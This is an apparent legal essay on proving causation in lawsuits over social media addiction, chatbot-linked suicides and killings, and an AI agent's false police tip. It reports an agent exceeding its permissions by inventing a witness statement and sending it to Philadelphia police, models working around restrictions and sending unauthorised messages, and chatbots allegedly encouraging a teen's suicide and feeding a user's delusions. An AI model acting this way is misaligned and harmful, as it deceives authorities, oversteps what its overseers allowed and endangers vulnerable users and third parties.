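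Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) illustrates the companies' point with an imagined Instagram that has the same infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and recommendations, but on which every post is a video of paint drying. Nobody would become addicted to it, the article argues, so the distinction between design and content fails. The example shows that content is a but-for cause. To test whether design is one too, we have to imagine the same videos in a library where a child must ask for each one by name. If she would have watched much less and stayed well, the design is also a but-for cause.

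That reply works for infinite scroll, because a designer can end the feed without changing any of the posts. But Techdirt is right about the recommendation system, the only component that learns, because its function is to choose the posts. A more carefully designed recommender would have shown K.G.M. different videos, so any harm it prevented would have been harm from content as well as from design.

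No court has yet ruled separately on that component in this case. Meta asked for a ruling that harm from recommended content was inseparable from other people's speech, and Google asked for one on its curated feeds. Judge Kuhl declined both requests on procedural grounds, because California judges can decide a whole claim at this stage but not one feature of it. According to *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict Is Troubling*, a critical piece from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, jurors were instructed that the companies were not liable for allowing or recommending other people's content, and were liable only if the design or operation of the platform was a substantial factor in the harm.

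Yet the plaintiff's theory included recommendation. R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech* lists, among the features she complained of, systems that continuously select material to hold a user's attention, and Goldfield's report blamed personalised algorithms. Jurors had to decide for themselves how to distinguish recommending a video from operating a platform. If they took the instruction strictly, they based the verdict on scrolling, autoplay and notifications, which can work without learning anything.

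### The verdict

At trial the companies argued that K.G.M.'s troubles had other causes. Meta pointed to her turbulent home life and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. Tech Policy Press' *Platform Design Litigation Yields Historic Verdicts Against Meta and Google* reports that the defence also blamed her disabilities. YouTube said that it was more like television than social media, that K.G.M. had used it less as she got older, and that she had watched Shorts for an average of about one minute a day since the feature began. The Shorts figure is good evidence against the complaint about infinite scroll on YouTube, but it does not cover autoplay on longer videos. According to Product Law Perspective (2026), the companies also argued that she kept watching because of the content rather than the scrolling, and that no warning would have changed her behaviour.

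Her lawyers answered that the companies' negligence only had to be a substantial factor in her illness. It did not have to be the sole cause, as an attorney stresses in an analysis for Thomson Reuters (2026). This defeats the argument about her home life if family trouble and Instagram both made her ill, but not if family trouble would have made her just as ill without Instagram. Under California law, negligence is ordinarily not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it.

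The therapists' silence is less damaging than Meta suggested. As the ABA Journal notes, social media addiction has no agreed definition, so a therapist who suspected it may have had no standard diagnosis to record. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, raised a stronger objection before it settled, arguing that K.G.M. already had mental health problems when she joined TikTok. Judge Kuhl left it to the jury to decide whether later use made them worse.

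The jurors deliberated for more than 40 hours over nine days, and ten of the twelve sided with K.G.M. On the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026), they found that Meta was negligent in the "design or operation" of Instagram and that it failed to give adequate warnings. They found that each was a substantial factor in causing her harm. They gave the same answers about YouTube on the court's *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026). Neither form had a question about a particular feature, period of her life or illness, so a juror who blamed autoplay would have given the same answers as one who blamed the recommendations.

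The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. It added another $3 million in punitive damages, which Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) reports in the same ratio, $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube. As in *Benavides*, the percentages only divide responsibility. Here the two companies' shares add up to 100%, so K.G.M.'s family and the people who posted the videos were assigned none. In principle, the jurors had already taken those causes into account in arriving at $3 million, because Judge Kuhl had ruled that they must not award damages for harm from the publication of content. Nobody outside the jury room can tell whether they made that deduction, or how.

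### Appeals and later cases

On June 9, 2026, Judge Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026) reports that she again rejected the Section 230 defence. In Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), K.G.M.'s lawyers quote her ruling that the evidence was "sufficient to support a finding" that Instagram's design features were a substantial factor. This is a modest standard, since a judge can think the evidence sufficient and still believe that another jury could reasonably have reached the opposite verdict.

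Meta appealed in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026), and YouTube followed within days. AEI expects Section 230 to be a central issue on appeal. In Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed*, the law professor Eric Goldman thinks the companies could also challenge causation, because K.G.M. had suffered trauma before the events in the case. The companies seem more likely to win on Section 230 than on causation, since appeals courts are reluctant to overturn a jury's findings of fact.

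In August Judge Kuhl denied Meta judgment on another set of negligence claims. According to MLex's *Meta denied judgment against claims in California social media addiction case* (2026), she reasoned that the plaintiffs had expert evidence tending to show that Meta's platforms can and do cause such harms, and that a jury could attribute the harm to Meta's design features rather than to a third party. K.G.M.'s case was already on appeal by then, so the ruling must belong to a later case, most likely that of K.D.B., an 18-year-old from Mississippi whose claim against Meta reached jury selection in October. The ruling decided only that a jury could hear the evidence, not that Meta had harmed anyone.

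No jury heard K.D.B.'s case. MyNewsLA's *Woman Settles With Meta; She, Second Plaintiff Proceed to Trial vs. Snap* (2026) reports that Meta settled with her on October 30. The following Monday, Snap settled with her and with S.J., a 16-year-old plaintiff, ending the second Los Angeles bellwether trial during jury selection, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*. Another plaintiff, R.K.C., had dropped his claim against Meta without payment in July, days before jury selection in his case, according to the Daily Journal's *Experts say early social media bellwether outcomes reveal strategy, not destiny*. The only evidence of how California jurors treat causation in these cases therefore comes from one divided jury.

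School districts have done worse in California's courts. They sued over what their pupils' addiction had cost them, and Judge Kuhl rejected their claims in 2024, partly because a district is not itself addicted or physically injured (Insurance Journal, 2024). In November 2026, a state appeals court refused to revive four districts' claims, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. But in the parallel federal litigation, an *Order Denying Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) let the Breathitt County school district's case continue.

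### What feedback does to the tests

It is logically possible to prove causation in a feedback loop, because each click and each recommendation is a cause of those that come after it. But it is hard to work out how much the user and the recommendation system each contributed.

In an invented example, a girl's own interest would lead her to watch 5 hours of videos a week. The recommender learns from what she watches and draws her back for additional viewing equal to 80% of the previous week's total. Her viewing climbs until it settles at 25 hours, because 5 + 0.8 × 25 = 25. With a more careful design that adds only 50%, it would settle at 10 hours, because 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 10. The careless design therefore accounts for 15 of her 25 hours. But without her own interest she would watch nothing, so her interest accounts for all 25. These contributions add up to 40 hours, more than she watched. The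 design and her interest are both but-for causes, and there is no single correct way to divide the 25 hours between them.

The example also shows why short experiments can mislead. If she watches 5 hours in the first week under either design, she watches 9 hours in the second week under the careless design and 7.5 under the careful one. A researcher who stopped there would find a gap of 1.5 hours, when the eventual gap is 15. The defendants criticised Goldfield for relying on short-term studies, but such studies may understate the harm where feedback is strong.

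The "substantial factor" test deals with part of this by letting a jury hold a platform liable even though the user's own choices helped shape her feed, which is the right result when both were necessary. But it gives jurors no way to find out whether the true rates are 80% and 50% or 80% and 79%. In the second case, a better design would have made almost no difference in the first few months. Judge Kuhl agreed with Google that the causal issues were "undeniably complex" and sent them to the jury, which answered by ticking a box.

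K.G.M.'s claim about warnings largely avoids the problem. Her mother learned of the dangers from a television programme, long after K.G.M. had started using the apps, and testified that if she had known earlier she "would have never given K.G.M. a phone." Jurors who believed this did not need to work out what a better recommender would have done over ten years, because without a phone there would have been much less for any recommender to learn from. The testimony is weaker because she gave it with hindsight and because K.G.M., who was watching YouTube at six, may have been using some other device. Even so, it is easier to predict how a mother would have responded to a clear warning than what a different algorithm would have learned from her daughter.

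## The chatbot death cases: a human decision between the output and the harm

Most of the users in the chatbot death cases died by suicide, in one case after killing someone else, so they cannot tell a jury how the product affected them, as K.G.M. could about Instagram. Their families say that a chatbot's messages led to the death. The companies reply that the user read those messages and decided what to do, and was often unwell before the first conversation. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal article, predicts that causation will decide the negligence and wrongful-death claims, which will depend heavily on the facts of each case. No judge or jury has yet made findings on those facts in any of the disputes below.

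### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he downloaded Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play characters, in April 2023. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became addicted within a couple of months, fell in love with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character, and withdrew from ordinary life. A therapist who didn't know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took his phone away. Five days later he found it and asked the character what it would say if he could "come home right now." The chatbot asked him to, and he died by suicide moments later.

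Garcia sued the developer, its founders and Google. Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of Garcia's claims go ahead in her *Order* (2025). Because the defendants had filed a motion to dismiss, she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true and decide whether the claims could succeed on that basis. She therefore made no finding that the app had harmed anyone.

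Conway held that Character.AI is a product so far as the claims arise from defects in the app, but not so far as they arise from ideas or expressions within it. Garcia had objected to sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, and also to the lack of age checks and reporting tools, the characters' human mannerisms, and users' inability to exclude indecent content. Conway reasoned that even if the conversations ultimately harmed Sewell, they were "only possible because of the alleged design defects."

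That is a but-for claim, and Garcia would have struggled to prove it for some of the defects. Until August 2024 the app was rated for ages 12 and over, so an age check would have let a 14-year-old in unless the company had also raised the minimum age or built a separate version for teenagers. Removing the stutters and the "typing" dots would have changed the conversations, but perhaps not enough to prevent his death. Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* calls the line between app and expression illusory, because nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does. This objection is stronger here than for Instagram's infinite scroll, since a chatbot does little except produce words.

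Conway found that the defendants had a duty because, by releasing the app, they had created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control. She was not persuaded by the narrower ground that they had the kind of control over Sewell that a hospital has over a patient. She based the duty on *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), in which Florida's Supreme Court separated two uses of foreseeability. A court deciding duty asks whether the activity creates a general zone of risk, while a court deciding proximate cause asks whether the defendant could have foreseen the specific injury that occurred. Conway decided only the duty question and did not rule on whether Sewell's suicide was a superseding cause.

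Judge Conway came closest to proximate cause when she discussed warnings. Garcia alleged that if she had known the dangers, she would have kept her son Sewell off the app and sought more help for him. The defendants objected that she had not described any habit of monitoring his technology or reading warnings, but Conway knew of no authority requiring Garcia to plead one. At trial Garcia would have needed evidence for her claim. The confiscation of Sewell's phone showed that his parents were willing to act, but also that he could get around them within five days. Goldman also asks whether a mother who did not use the app would ever have seen a warning inside it.

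The order also kept Google in the case. Garcia alleged that Character.AI's underlying model began at Google and that the app could not have existed without Google's computing hardware. Conway found this sufficient to allege that Google had made a component of the product and substantially participated in integrating it. Many companies supply models and computing power to others, so a jury's view of Google's role would have mattered well beyond this case.

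*Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), a set of lecture slides, records that in July 2025 Conway refused to let the defendants appeal the order early. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, so no jury reached a verdict. The order remains a trial judge's opinion about what Garcia was entitled to try to prove.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. The *First Amended Complaint*, by his parents' lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges a chain of causes that starts with competition from Google and others. The lawyers say that OpenAI launched its GPT-4o model in May 2024 with features meant to keep users engaged: a memory that stored personal details, a humanlike manner and a strong tendency to agree with the user. They say that days earlier, OpenAI had dropped a rule that ChatGPT should refuse to discuss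 self-harm, and instead told it to "provide a space for users to feel heard and understood."

Adam started using ChatGPT regularly for homework that September. By late autumn he was telling it about suicidal thoughts. His parents allege that it became his closest confidant, drew him away from his family, and gave him information about methods. They also allege that when he wrote that he wanted someone to discover his plan and stop him, it urged him to keep his family from finding out.

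This last allegation is probably the best for proving causation, because it concerns a moment when he was considering something that might have saved him. A jury would have to believe that after a careful reply he would have gone ahead and let his family find out, and that they would then have got him help in time. It would not have to imagine seven months of different conversations.

OpenAI answered in November 2025 that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT." Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's main grounds. OpenAI said Adam had told the chatbot that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, and that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to crisis services and people he trusted. According to OpenAI, he had also said that he reached out repeatedly to people around him, who ignored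 him. OpenAI added that he had broken its terms of use, which, as PC Gamer notes, prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm.

His earlier suicidal thoughts are relevant to factual cause only if he would have died at about the same time with a properly designed chatbot. Under tort law, a defendant must take the victim as it finds him, so his vulnerability alone is no excuse. The possibility that he might have died some years later is no excuse either, because shortening a life counts as causing a death, although a jury may award less for it. Most people who have suicidal thoughts do not die by suicide, and he had lived with his for several years. But his parents have the burden of proof, and they must do more than show that OpenAI cannot prove he would have died anyway.

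A user's vulnerability can also make causation harder for the family to prove. Suppose, with invented figures, that careless design adds 5 percentage points to a user's risk of suicide. If the risk would otherwise have been 1%, it becomes 6%, and the probability that the carelessness caused a given death is 5/6. If it would otherwise have been 10%, it becomes 15%, and the probability falls to 1/3. The second user's family would lose on statistics alone, although the company did the same thing to both users and could more easily have foreseen the second death. Families of vulnerable users therefore need evidence from the conversations.

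The 100 referrals are good evidence that OpenAI took some care and weaker evidence about causation. They suggest that one more helpline number would not have saved him, but his parents' complaint is about everything else the chatbot wrote. They count more than 300 chats a day by April, so 100 referrals over several months would be a small part of what he read. The relevant alternative is a chatbot that made the referral and then stopped discussing the subject.

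The friends or relatives who allegedly ignored him may also have been but-for causes of his death, but a harm can have several. California law treats a user's misuse of a product as the sole cause of a harm only if the misuse was so extraordinary that the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it. A company whose terms of use forbid using its product for suicide has plainly foreseen that someone might use it that way. The Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act."

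### When a suicide breaks the causal chain

The companies have an older argument that does not depend on the facts of the conversations. American courts traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate, independent act and therefore as a superseding cause. Suppose a careless driver disables a cyclist, who falls into despair and takes her own life a year later. Under that rule, the driver would pay for her injuries but not for her death, even if the crash was clearly a but-for cause.

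Courts have made several exceptions. A hospital or jail that takes someone into custody can be liable for failing to prevent a suicide, because preventing it is part of what the institution undertook to do. A defendant can also be liable if its carelessness made the victim so mentally ill that he could not understand what he was doing or could not resist the impulse to do it. This second exception appears in section 455 of the Restatement (Second), which uses the phrase "delirium or insanity."

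California adopted a similar rule in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960). A negligent person is liable for a suicide if the negligence caused a mental condition in which the victim could not control the suicidal impulse. If the victim could have controlled it, the suicide is an independent act and the negligent person is not liable. The court was stricter with defendants who meant to cause serious mental distress, holding them liable if that distress was a substantial factor in the suicide.

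This rule fits *Raine* awkwardly. Raine's parents describe months of discussion and planning, which a defence lawyer would call deliberation. They could answer that the chatbot's constant validation destroyed his ability to resist, but they would need a psychiatrist to reach that opinion without being able to examine him.

The plaintiffs have a better argument under the newer risk test of the Restatement (Third). If letting a chatbot discuss suicide at length with a teenager is careless, the main reason is that he might die by suicide. It would be odd if the event that the company should have guarded against released it from liability. The same reasoning explains the hospital exception, and a court could apply it to a chatbot even though OpenAI did not have custody of its users.

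Statutes may also help plaintiffs. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that four of the first eight coordinated cases against OpenAI rely on negligence per se, which treats a breach of a safety law as carelessness. The plaintiffs' lawyers cite the California law that makes aiding a suicide a crime. Since that law exists to prevent suicides, a court that found a breach could hardly treat the suicide as too remote. The court would first have to decide whether a company can aid a suicide through software, and what state of mind the crime requires.

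### Violence against other people

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, at their home in Connecticut and then himself, after months of conversation with ChatGPT. Both estates have sued OpenAI, claiming that GPT-4o confirmed and expanded Soelberg's delusions, including a belief that his mother was plotting against him. The executor of Adams's estate, First County Bank, filed in state court in San Francisco, and the administrator of Soelberg's estate, Emily Lyons, filed in federal court.

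The superseding-cause test therefore has to be applied to the same conversations in two ways, because the intervening act is a suicide in his estate's case and a homicide by a third party in hers. OpenAI asked the federal court to defer to the state case because it covered the same ground. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. He reasoned that whether the model encouraged violence towards others in a way that caused her death "is not necessarily coextensive" with whether it encouraged self-harm in a way that caused his. The risk that OpenAI knew or should have known about might also differ. He ruled on which court should hear the case and made no finding on causation.

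The delusions help his estate under the traditional rule, because a man who believes that his mother is trying to kill him is closer to the "insanity" exception than a teenager who plans his death over several weeks. But OpenAI can argue that he was already delusional. Lyons alleges that the chatbot created and expanded a world he was "more than ready to believe," and that the deaths would not have occurred but for his "relationship" with it. As in *Doull*, however, the comparison is with what would have happened if ChatGPT had had reasonable safeguards, which might have left many of the delusions intact.

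When the harm is a third party's crime, as in the Colorado cab case, the plaintiff has to show that violence was one of the risks that made the defendant's conduct careless. This is usually harder when the victim is a stranger rather than the user, because a user who talks about suicide reveals both the danger and the likely victim, while one who is merely angry or paranoid reveals neither.

The difficulty arises in a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, brought by a widow who says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband. In September 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's argument that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting.

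The strength of this argument depends on the alleged breach. OpenAI's ignorance of the plan is a strong answer to the claim that it should have warned someone, because nobody can report a plan they do not know about, but a weak answer to the claim that ChatGPT should never have helped a user prepare an attack. A company can foresee that some users will ask for help with violence without knowing who they are. According to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, the widow argued in her October reply that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI from the suit. That issue is separate from causation, and Conway left it open in *Garcia*, where she was "not prepared to hold" that a chatbot's output is speech.

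In *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), California required therapists to take reasonable care to protect a person whom a patient had threatened. OpenAI has far more users than any therapist has patients, and in August 2025 it claimed 700 million a week. If one in a million were planning an attack (an invented rate), that would be 700 people. A monitoring system that caught all of them and wrongly flagged only one in 1,000 of the others would also flag about 700,000 harmless users. This is a good reason not to require a call to the police after every automatic flag, but it hardly applies once a person has read the conversation.

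Other lawsuits allege that this happened before a shooting in Canada. Edelson PC (2026), which represents the plaintiffs, says OpenAI's leadership overruled a recommendation to notify the police and deactivated the user's account instead. The complaints allege that the user then opened a second account and continued. If this is true, foreseeability should be fairly easy to prove, and the dispute would shift to factual cause, which requires the plaintiffs to show what the police would have done with the report. The second account also casts doubt on whether blocking a user is enough to prevent harm.

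### Which ChatGPT is the alternative?

The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) joined twelve cases, including *Raine* and First County Bank's suit, for pretrial management as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases (JCCP 5431). OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines and the bank opposed it. The order, dated February 3, paused the cases until a coordination judge took over. By August that judge, Ethan Schulman, was approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). These steps don't address the merits, and a trial is still far off.

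The plaintiffs who asked for coordination argued that their eight cases involved the same product and even the same version. The name may be the same, but OpenAI changes models without renaming them. Two weeks after Adam Raine's death, for example, it withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too flattering. His parents also allege a change during the seven months he used it. They say that on February 12, 2025, OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and told ChatGPT only to "take extra care in risky situations."

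The alleged breach determines which version of ChatGPT a court should imagine. If the breach was dropping the refusal rule in May 2024, the court should imagine GPT-4o with that rule from Adam's first message in September. He never used ChatGPT while the rule was in force, so the court can't use his history as a comparison, and every conversation might have gone differently. If the breach was the February change, the court can keep everything up to February 12 as it was, including what ChatGPT had stored about him, and vary only the last two months. That is much easier to reconstruct but explains less, because by his parents' account the chatbot was already discussing methods in January.

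They point to what happened after the February change. His use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April, and messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold. But if "a few dozen" means about 30, his total use also rose tenfold, so the share of his messages that mentioned self-harm may not have changed. The increase could still mean that the update drew him into longer conversations, or that he was becoming more ill. OpenAI could help settle this by checking whether other users' conversations about self-harm changed on the same date. A sudden change among thousands of users would point to the update, since they would not all have become more ill on February 12.

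Restoring an old rule may be simple or nearly impossible. If the rule was text given to the model before each conversation, an expert can put the text back and run a saved copy of the model. If OpenAI trained the rule into the model's weights, testing the alternative would require a model that nobody has built.

According to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), the family of Zane Shamblin, who was 23, alleges that ChatGPT caused his illness and suicide after its upgrade to GPT-4o. This wording suggests comparing GPT-4o with the model before the upgrade. That earlier model actually existed, but it was not necessarily designed with care.

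Later versions of ChatGPT may provide an easier comparison. After the Raines sued, OpenAI announced controls that let parents limit a teenager's use and receive an alert if ChatGPT detects acute distress. With an alert, much of the causal question would be what the parents would have done, and they can testify about that. They would still have to show that they would have switched the controls on and that the system would have detected the danger. California generally bars evidence of later improvements to prove negligence, but its Supreme Court allowed such evidence in strict liability cases in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974). The Raines have pleaded both negligence and strict liability.

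Because the chatbot has stored memory, an expert who types Adam's last questions into a new account is testing a different system from the one Adam used. The expert needs the whole conversation, the stored notes from that day, and the exact version of the system with its instructions. Ordinary chat logs contain the conversation and perhaps little else.

Even so, the logs are better evidence than courts usually have about a suicide. They show what the user read and when, and how he replied. The same message can also hurt both sides. OpenAI's evidence of Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts comes from what he told ChatGPT, so each message that supports the argument about prior vulnerability also shows that OpenAI's system had received notice of the danger. The logs cannot show how Adam would have answered a message that the chatbot never sent.

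Selected excerpts are a poor basis for judging these cases. OpenAI complained that the Raines had quoted only parts of the chats, and submitted the full transcripts under seal, according to The Decoder. Families of people attacked by a user start with less of the record, because the account belonged to the attacker. The bank's complaint for Suzanne Adams's estate drew on conversations that had appeared on social media. Courts can order companies to disclose more. In April 2026 a San Francisco judge gave OpenAI a few days to hand over a man's chat logs to lawyers for his ex-girlfriend, who feared he would attack her, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

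## An agent that acts without being asked: the false police tip

In the chatbot death cases, a user read what the chatbot wrote before deciding what to do. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model that its developer, Anthropic, was running as an agent in an automated test, sent the Philadelphia police a false witness statement about a murder. No person had asked for the statement or read it before it was sent. The police system marked the tip as spam, so nobody has an injury to sue over. The incident is still a good test of foreseeability, because no user shares the blame and the result depends largely on how broadly a court describes the harm.

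### The tip

Anthropic had told the model to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page described an unsolved homicide and had a form for tips. According to the company's account, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions." The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area" around a street named on the page, although the page contained no description of the killer.

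Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on September 28, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It told the police nine days after that. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found the submission in the website's records and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. The police called the delay "unacceptable."

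Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the incident without naming the police department, along with cases in which the company's models exploited software flaws or got round limits on access to data. Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact", and it turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It attributed most of the behaviour to what it calls persistence, in which a model that cannot complete a task works around a restriction instead of stopping.

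The false tip does not fit that description well, because no restriction seems to have blocked the model. The model had to find something to do on a page with a form, and it filled in the form. This would matter in a lawsuit, because the fault may lie in a model's training if it disobeys a clear instruction, but is more likely to lie with whoever wrote the instruction if there is a gap in it.

There is also no sign that the model had learned anything new since its release in October 2025. Its behaviour was hard to predict because Anthropic had picked the page at random and let the model choose the task.

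The spam filter determined whether anyone got hurt, but it did not change how careful Anthropic had been. The legal scholar Jonathan Cardi makes the same point about two friends who drive home equally drunk. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They were equally negligent, because both exposed other people to the same range of dangers.

### Supposing that someone had been detained

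Suppose the filter had let the tip through, a detective had read it, and on July 20 the police had detained a man who lived on the street it mentioned. They release him after two days, and he sues Anthropic for negligence. Anthropic was both the developer and the deployer, so he does not have to work out which of two companies to blame.

To apply the but-for test, he has to say what Anthropic should have done differently, and the obvious answer is that it should have banned form submissions in the instructions. He would then have to prove that the model would have obeyed. That is not certain, because Fortune mentions another incident in which an Anthropic model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission. According to a Korean summary of the company's report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), Anthropic thinks that clearer task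 descriptions might have avoided some of the failures. That is not enough to show that a ban would more likely than not have prevented this one.

An expert could test this by running the same model on the same page many times, with and without the ban. If it sent a false tip in 20 of every 1,000 runs without the ban and in 5 with it (invented figures), the ban would have prevented three false tips out of four. That would be enough for the plaintiff, assuming the ban never prompts a tip the model would not otherwise have sent. The expert would need a copy of the page, since running the test on the real site would send the police more false tips.

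He would do better to argue that Anthropic should have used software to block every submission, or tested the model on copies of websites. His argument would then not depend on whether the model followed instructions. As with the pharmacy chatbot that lacked a dose check, a court could be confident about the result without knowing why the model wrote what it did.

He could also complain that Anthropic took too long to find the tip, but this argument depends on the dates. If someone had read the logs the next morning and called the police, he would have stayed at home on July 20. A weekly review would probably have come too late for him, though it would have prevented the police from detaining another man in September.

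Whichever breach he chooses, he must also prove that the police would not have detained him anyway. This may be the weakest part of his case. The tip did not name or describe anyone. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), the US Supreme Court held that an anonymous tip that a young man was carrying a gun did not by itself justify stopping and searching him. The detectives would therefore have needed something else, such as a neighbour's statement. If they would have detained him on that statement alone, the tip made no difference. If they acted only because the tip and the statement seemed to match, both are but-for causes of the detention.

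Anthropic would next argue that the detectives' decision was a superseding cause. This argument looks weak under the Restatement's risk test, since a false witness statement is dangerous mainly because the police may believe it. Carelessness by the detectives would probably not make their decision a superseding cause, but inventing further evidence against the man probably would.

Anthropic might have more success with a policy argument. Many American courts are reluctant to hold people liable for honest mistakes in what they tell the police, because the fear of a lawsuit would discourage witnesses. But that reason doesn't extend to the model, because it had not witnessed anything.

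### The kind of harm and the path to it

The remaining issue is foreseeability. Anthropic's lawyers would say that nobody could have expected a model with a routine web-browsing task to pose as a witness to a murder. The man's lawyers would say that anyone who gives an agent access to live websites should expect it to act there without permission. Both could be true, so the court has to decide which description of the event to use.

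As in the example of the child with the loaded gun, the kind of harm must be foreseeable, but the exact path to it usually need not be. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, quotes a Connecticut court's test, which is whether the injury was "of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk". Courts applying such rules have accepted some odd paths. In *Bunting v. Hogsett*, an old Pennsylvania case, a collision sent a railway engine round a circular track until it struck a passenger in a second crash. In a New York case from 1938, a taxi hit a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander while people were removing the taxi. Abungu cites both cases to explain that an unexpected chain of events or an unexpected victim can defeat a claim, but the courts found both injuries foreseeable.

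Two cases show that liability can depend on how a court describes an accident. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a paraffin lamp fell into an open manhole and exploded, burning a boy. The House of Lords held the defendants liable because a lamp can obviously burn a child, even if nobody would have expected an explosion. In *Doughty v Turner* (1964), a cover slipped into a vat of extremely hot liquid, which erupted a minute or two later and burned a worker. The Court of Appeal treated an eruption as a different kind of accident from a splash, and the worker lost. It is hard to see why the courts focused on the burn in the boy's case but on the eruption in the worker's.

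The Restatement's test helps somewhat, because it ties the description to what made the conduct careless. Neither side's description of the false tip passes. "A false tip about a murder" is too narrow, since it describes the path to the harm. "Unauthorised actions on live websites" describes what the agent does but leaves out any harm to a person, so it would also cover an agent that signs a stranger up for a newsletter.

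A better description of the harm would be that false information reaches an organisation that acts on such information, and someone suffers as a result. That harm is a good reason not to let an unsupervised agent submit forms. The description would cover a false report to a child-protection agency or a false complaint to someone's employer, but not a hospital computer that failed because the agent's visits had overloaded it. The supposed detention fits this description, and a court could say so without holding that every possible misbehaviour of an AI system is foreseeable.

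The court would then look at what a reasonable developer knew by July 18. The instructions are evidence that Anthropic expected trouble on live sites, because a developer has little reason to forbid purchases unless the model might make them. Anthropic could answer that the instructions show it was taking care.

Earlier findings also help the plaintiff. In February 2026, Anthropic published a report on sabotage risks which, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*, described its Claude Opus 4.6 model sending unauthorised emails in tests. O'Reilly's *whistle blowing models* discusses earlier experiments in which Anthropic's models tried to contact the police when someone asked them to do something that might be illegal. Those models reacted to apparent wrongdoing, whereas Haiku invented its evidence, so a defence lawyer could fairly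 say that the experiments revealed a different risk. But together, the findings make it hard to claim that nobody could have imagined an uninvited message to an outside authority.

Evidence from after July 18 should not count, because jurors who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Anthropic reported more serious cybersecurity incidents on July 30 and September 9, but neither report shows what the company should have foreseen on July 18. The July 30 report would be relevant if the complaint were that nobody searched the logs in August, since by then Anthropic had publicly acknowledged that its tests could go wrong.

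The random choice of pages also favours the plaintiff, even though nobody could have predicted that the model would reach that particular page. A developer who runs enough random tests should expect rare events, even if it cannot say which ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that one page in 10,000 has a form through which false information could get someone into serious trouble. A test that visits 50,000 random pages has a better than 99% chance of reaching at least one of them.

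Companies that publish their models' failures give plaintiffs evidence to use against them. O'Reilly praises Anthropic's openness and suggests that most of its competitors would rather have kept quiet. The disadvantage is smaller because courts ask what a reasonable developer would have known, which includes what other companies have published. A competitor that ran the same test in July 2026 could not easily claim that it didn't know about Anthropic's reports.

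### Unpredictability as a choice

Abungu thinks developers should get little benefit from arguing that their agents are unpredictable, because the developers made them that way. Engineers decide which aspects of a problem to specify and which to leave to the system. Abungu calls these decisions abstraction choices, borrowing from the legal scholar Andrew Selbst and colleagues. A developer that uses a large neural network gains accuracy but gives up the ability to explain each output. A developer that uses reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out strategies and learns from a numerical reward, gives up the ability to specify what the system will do in every situation.

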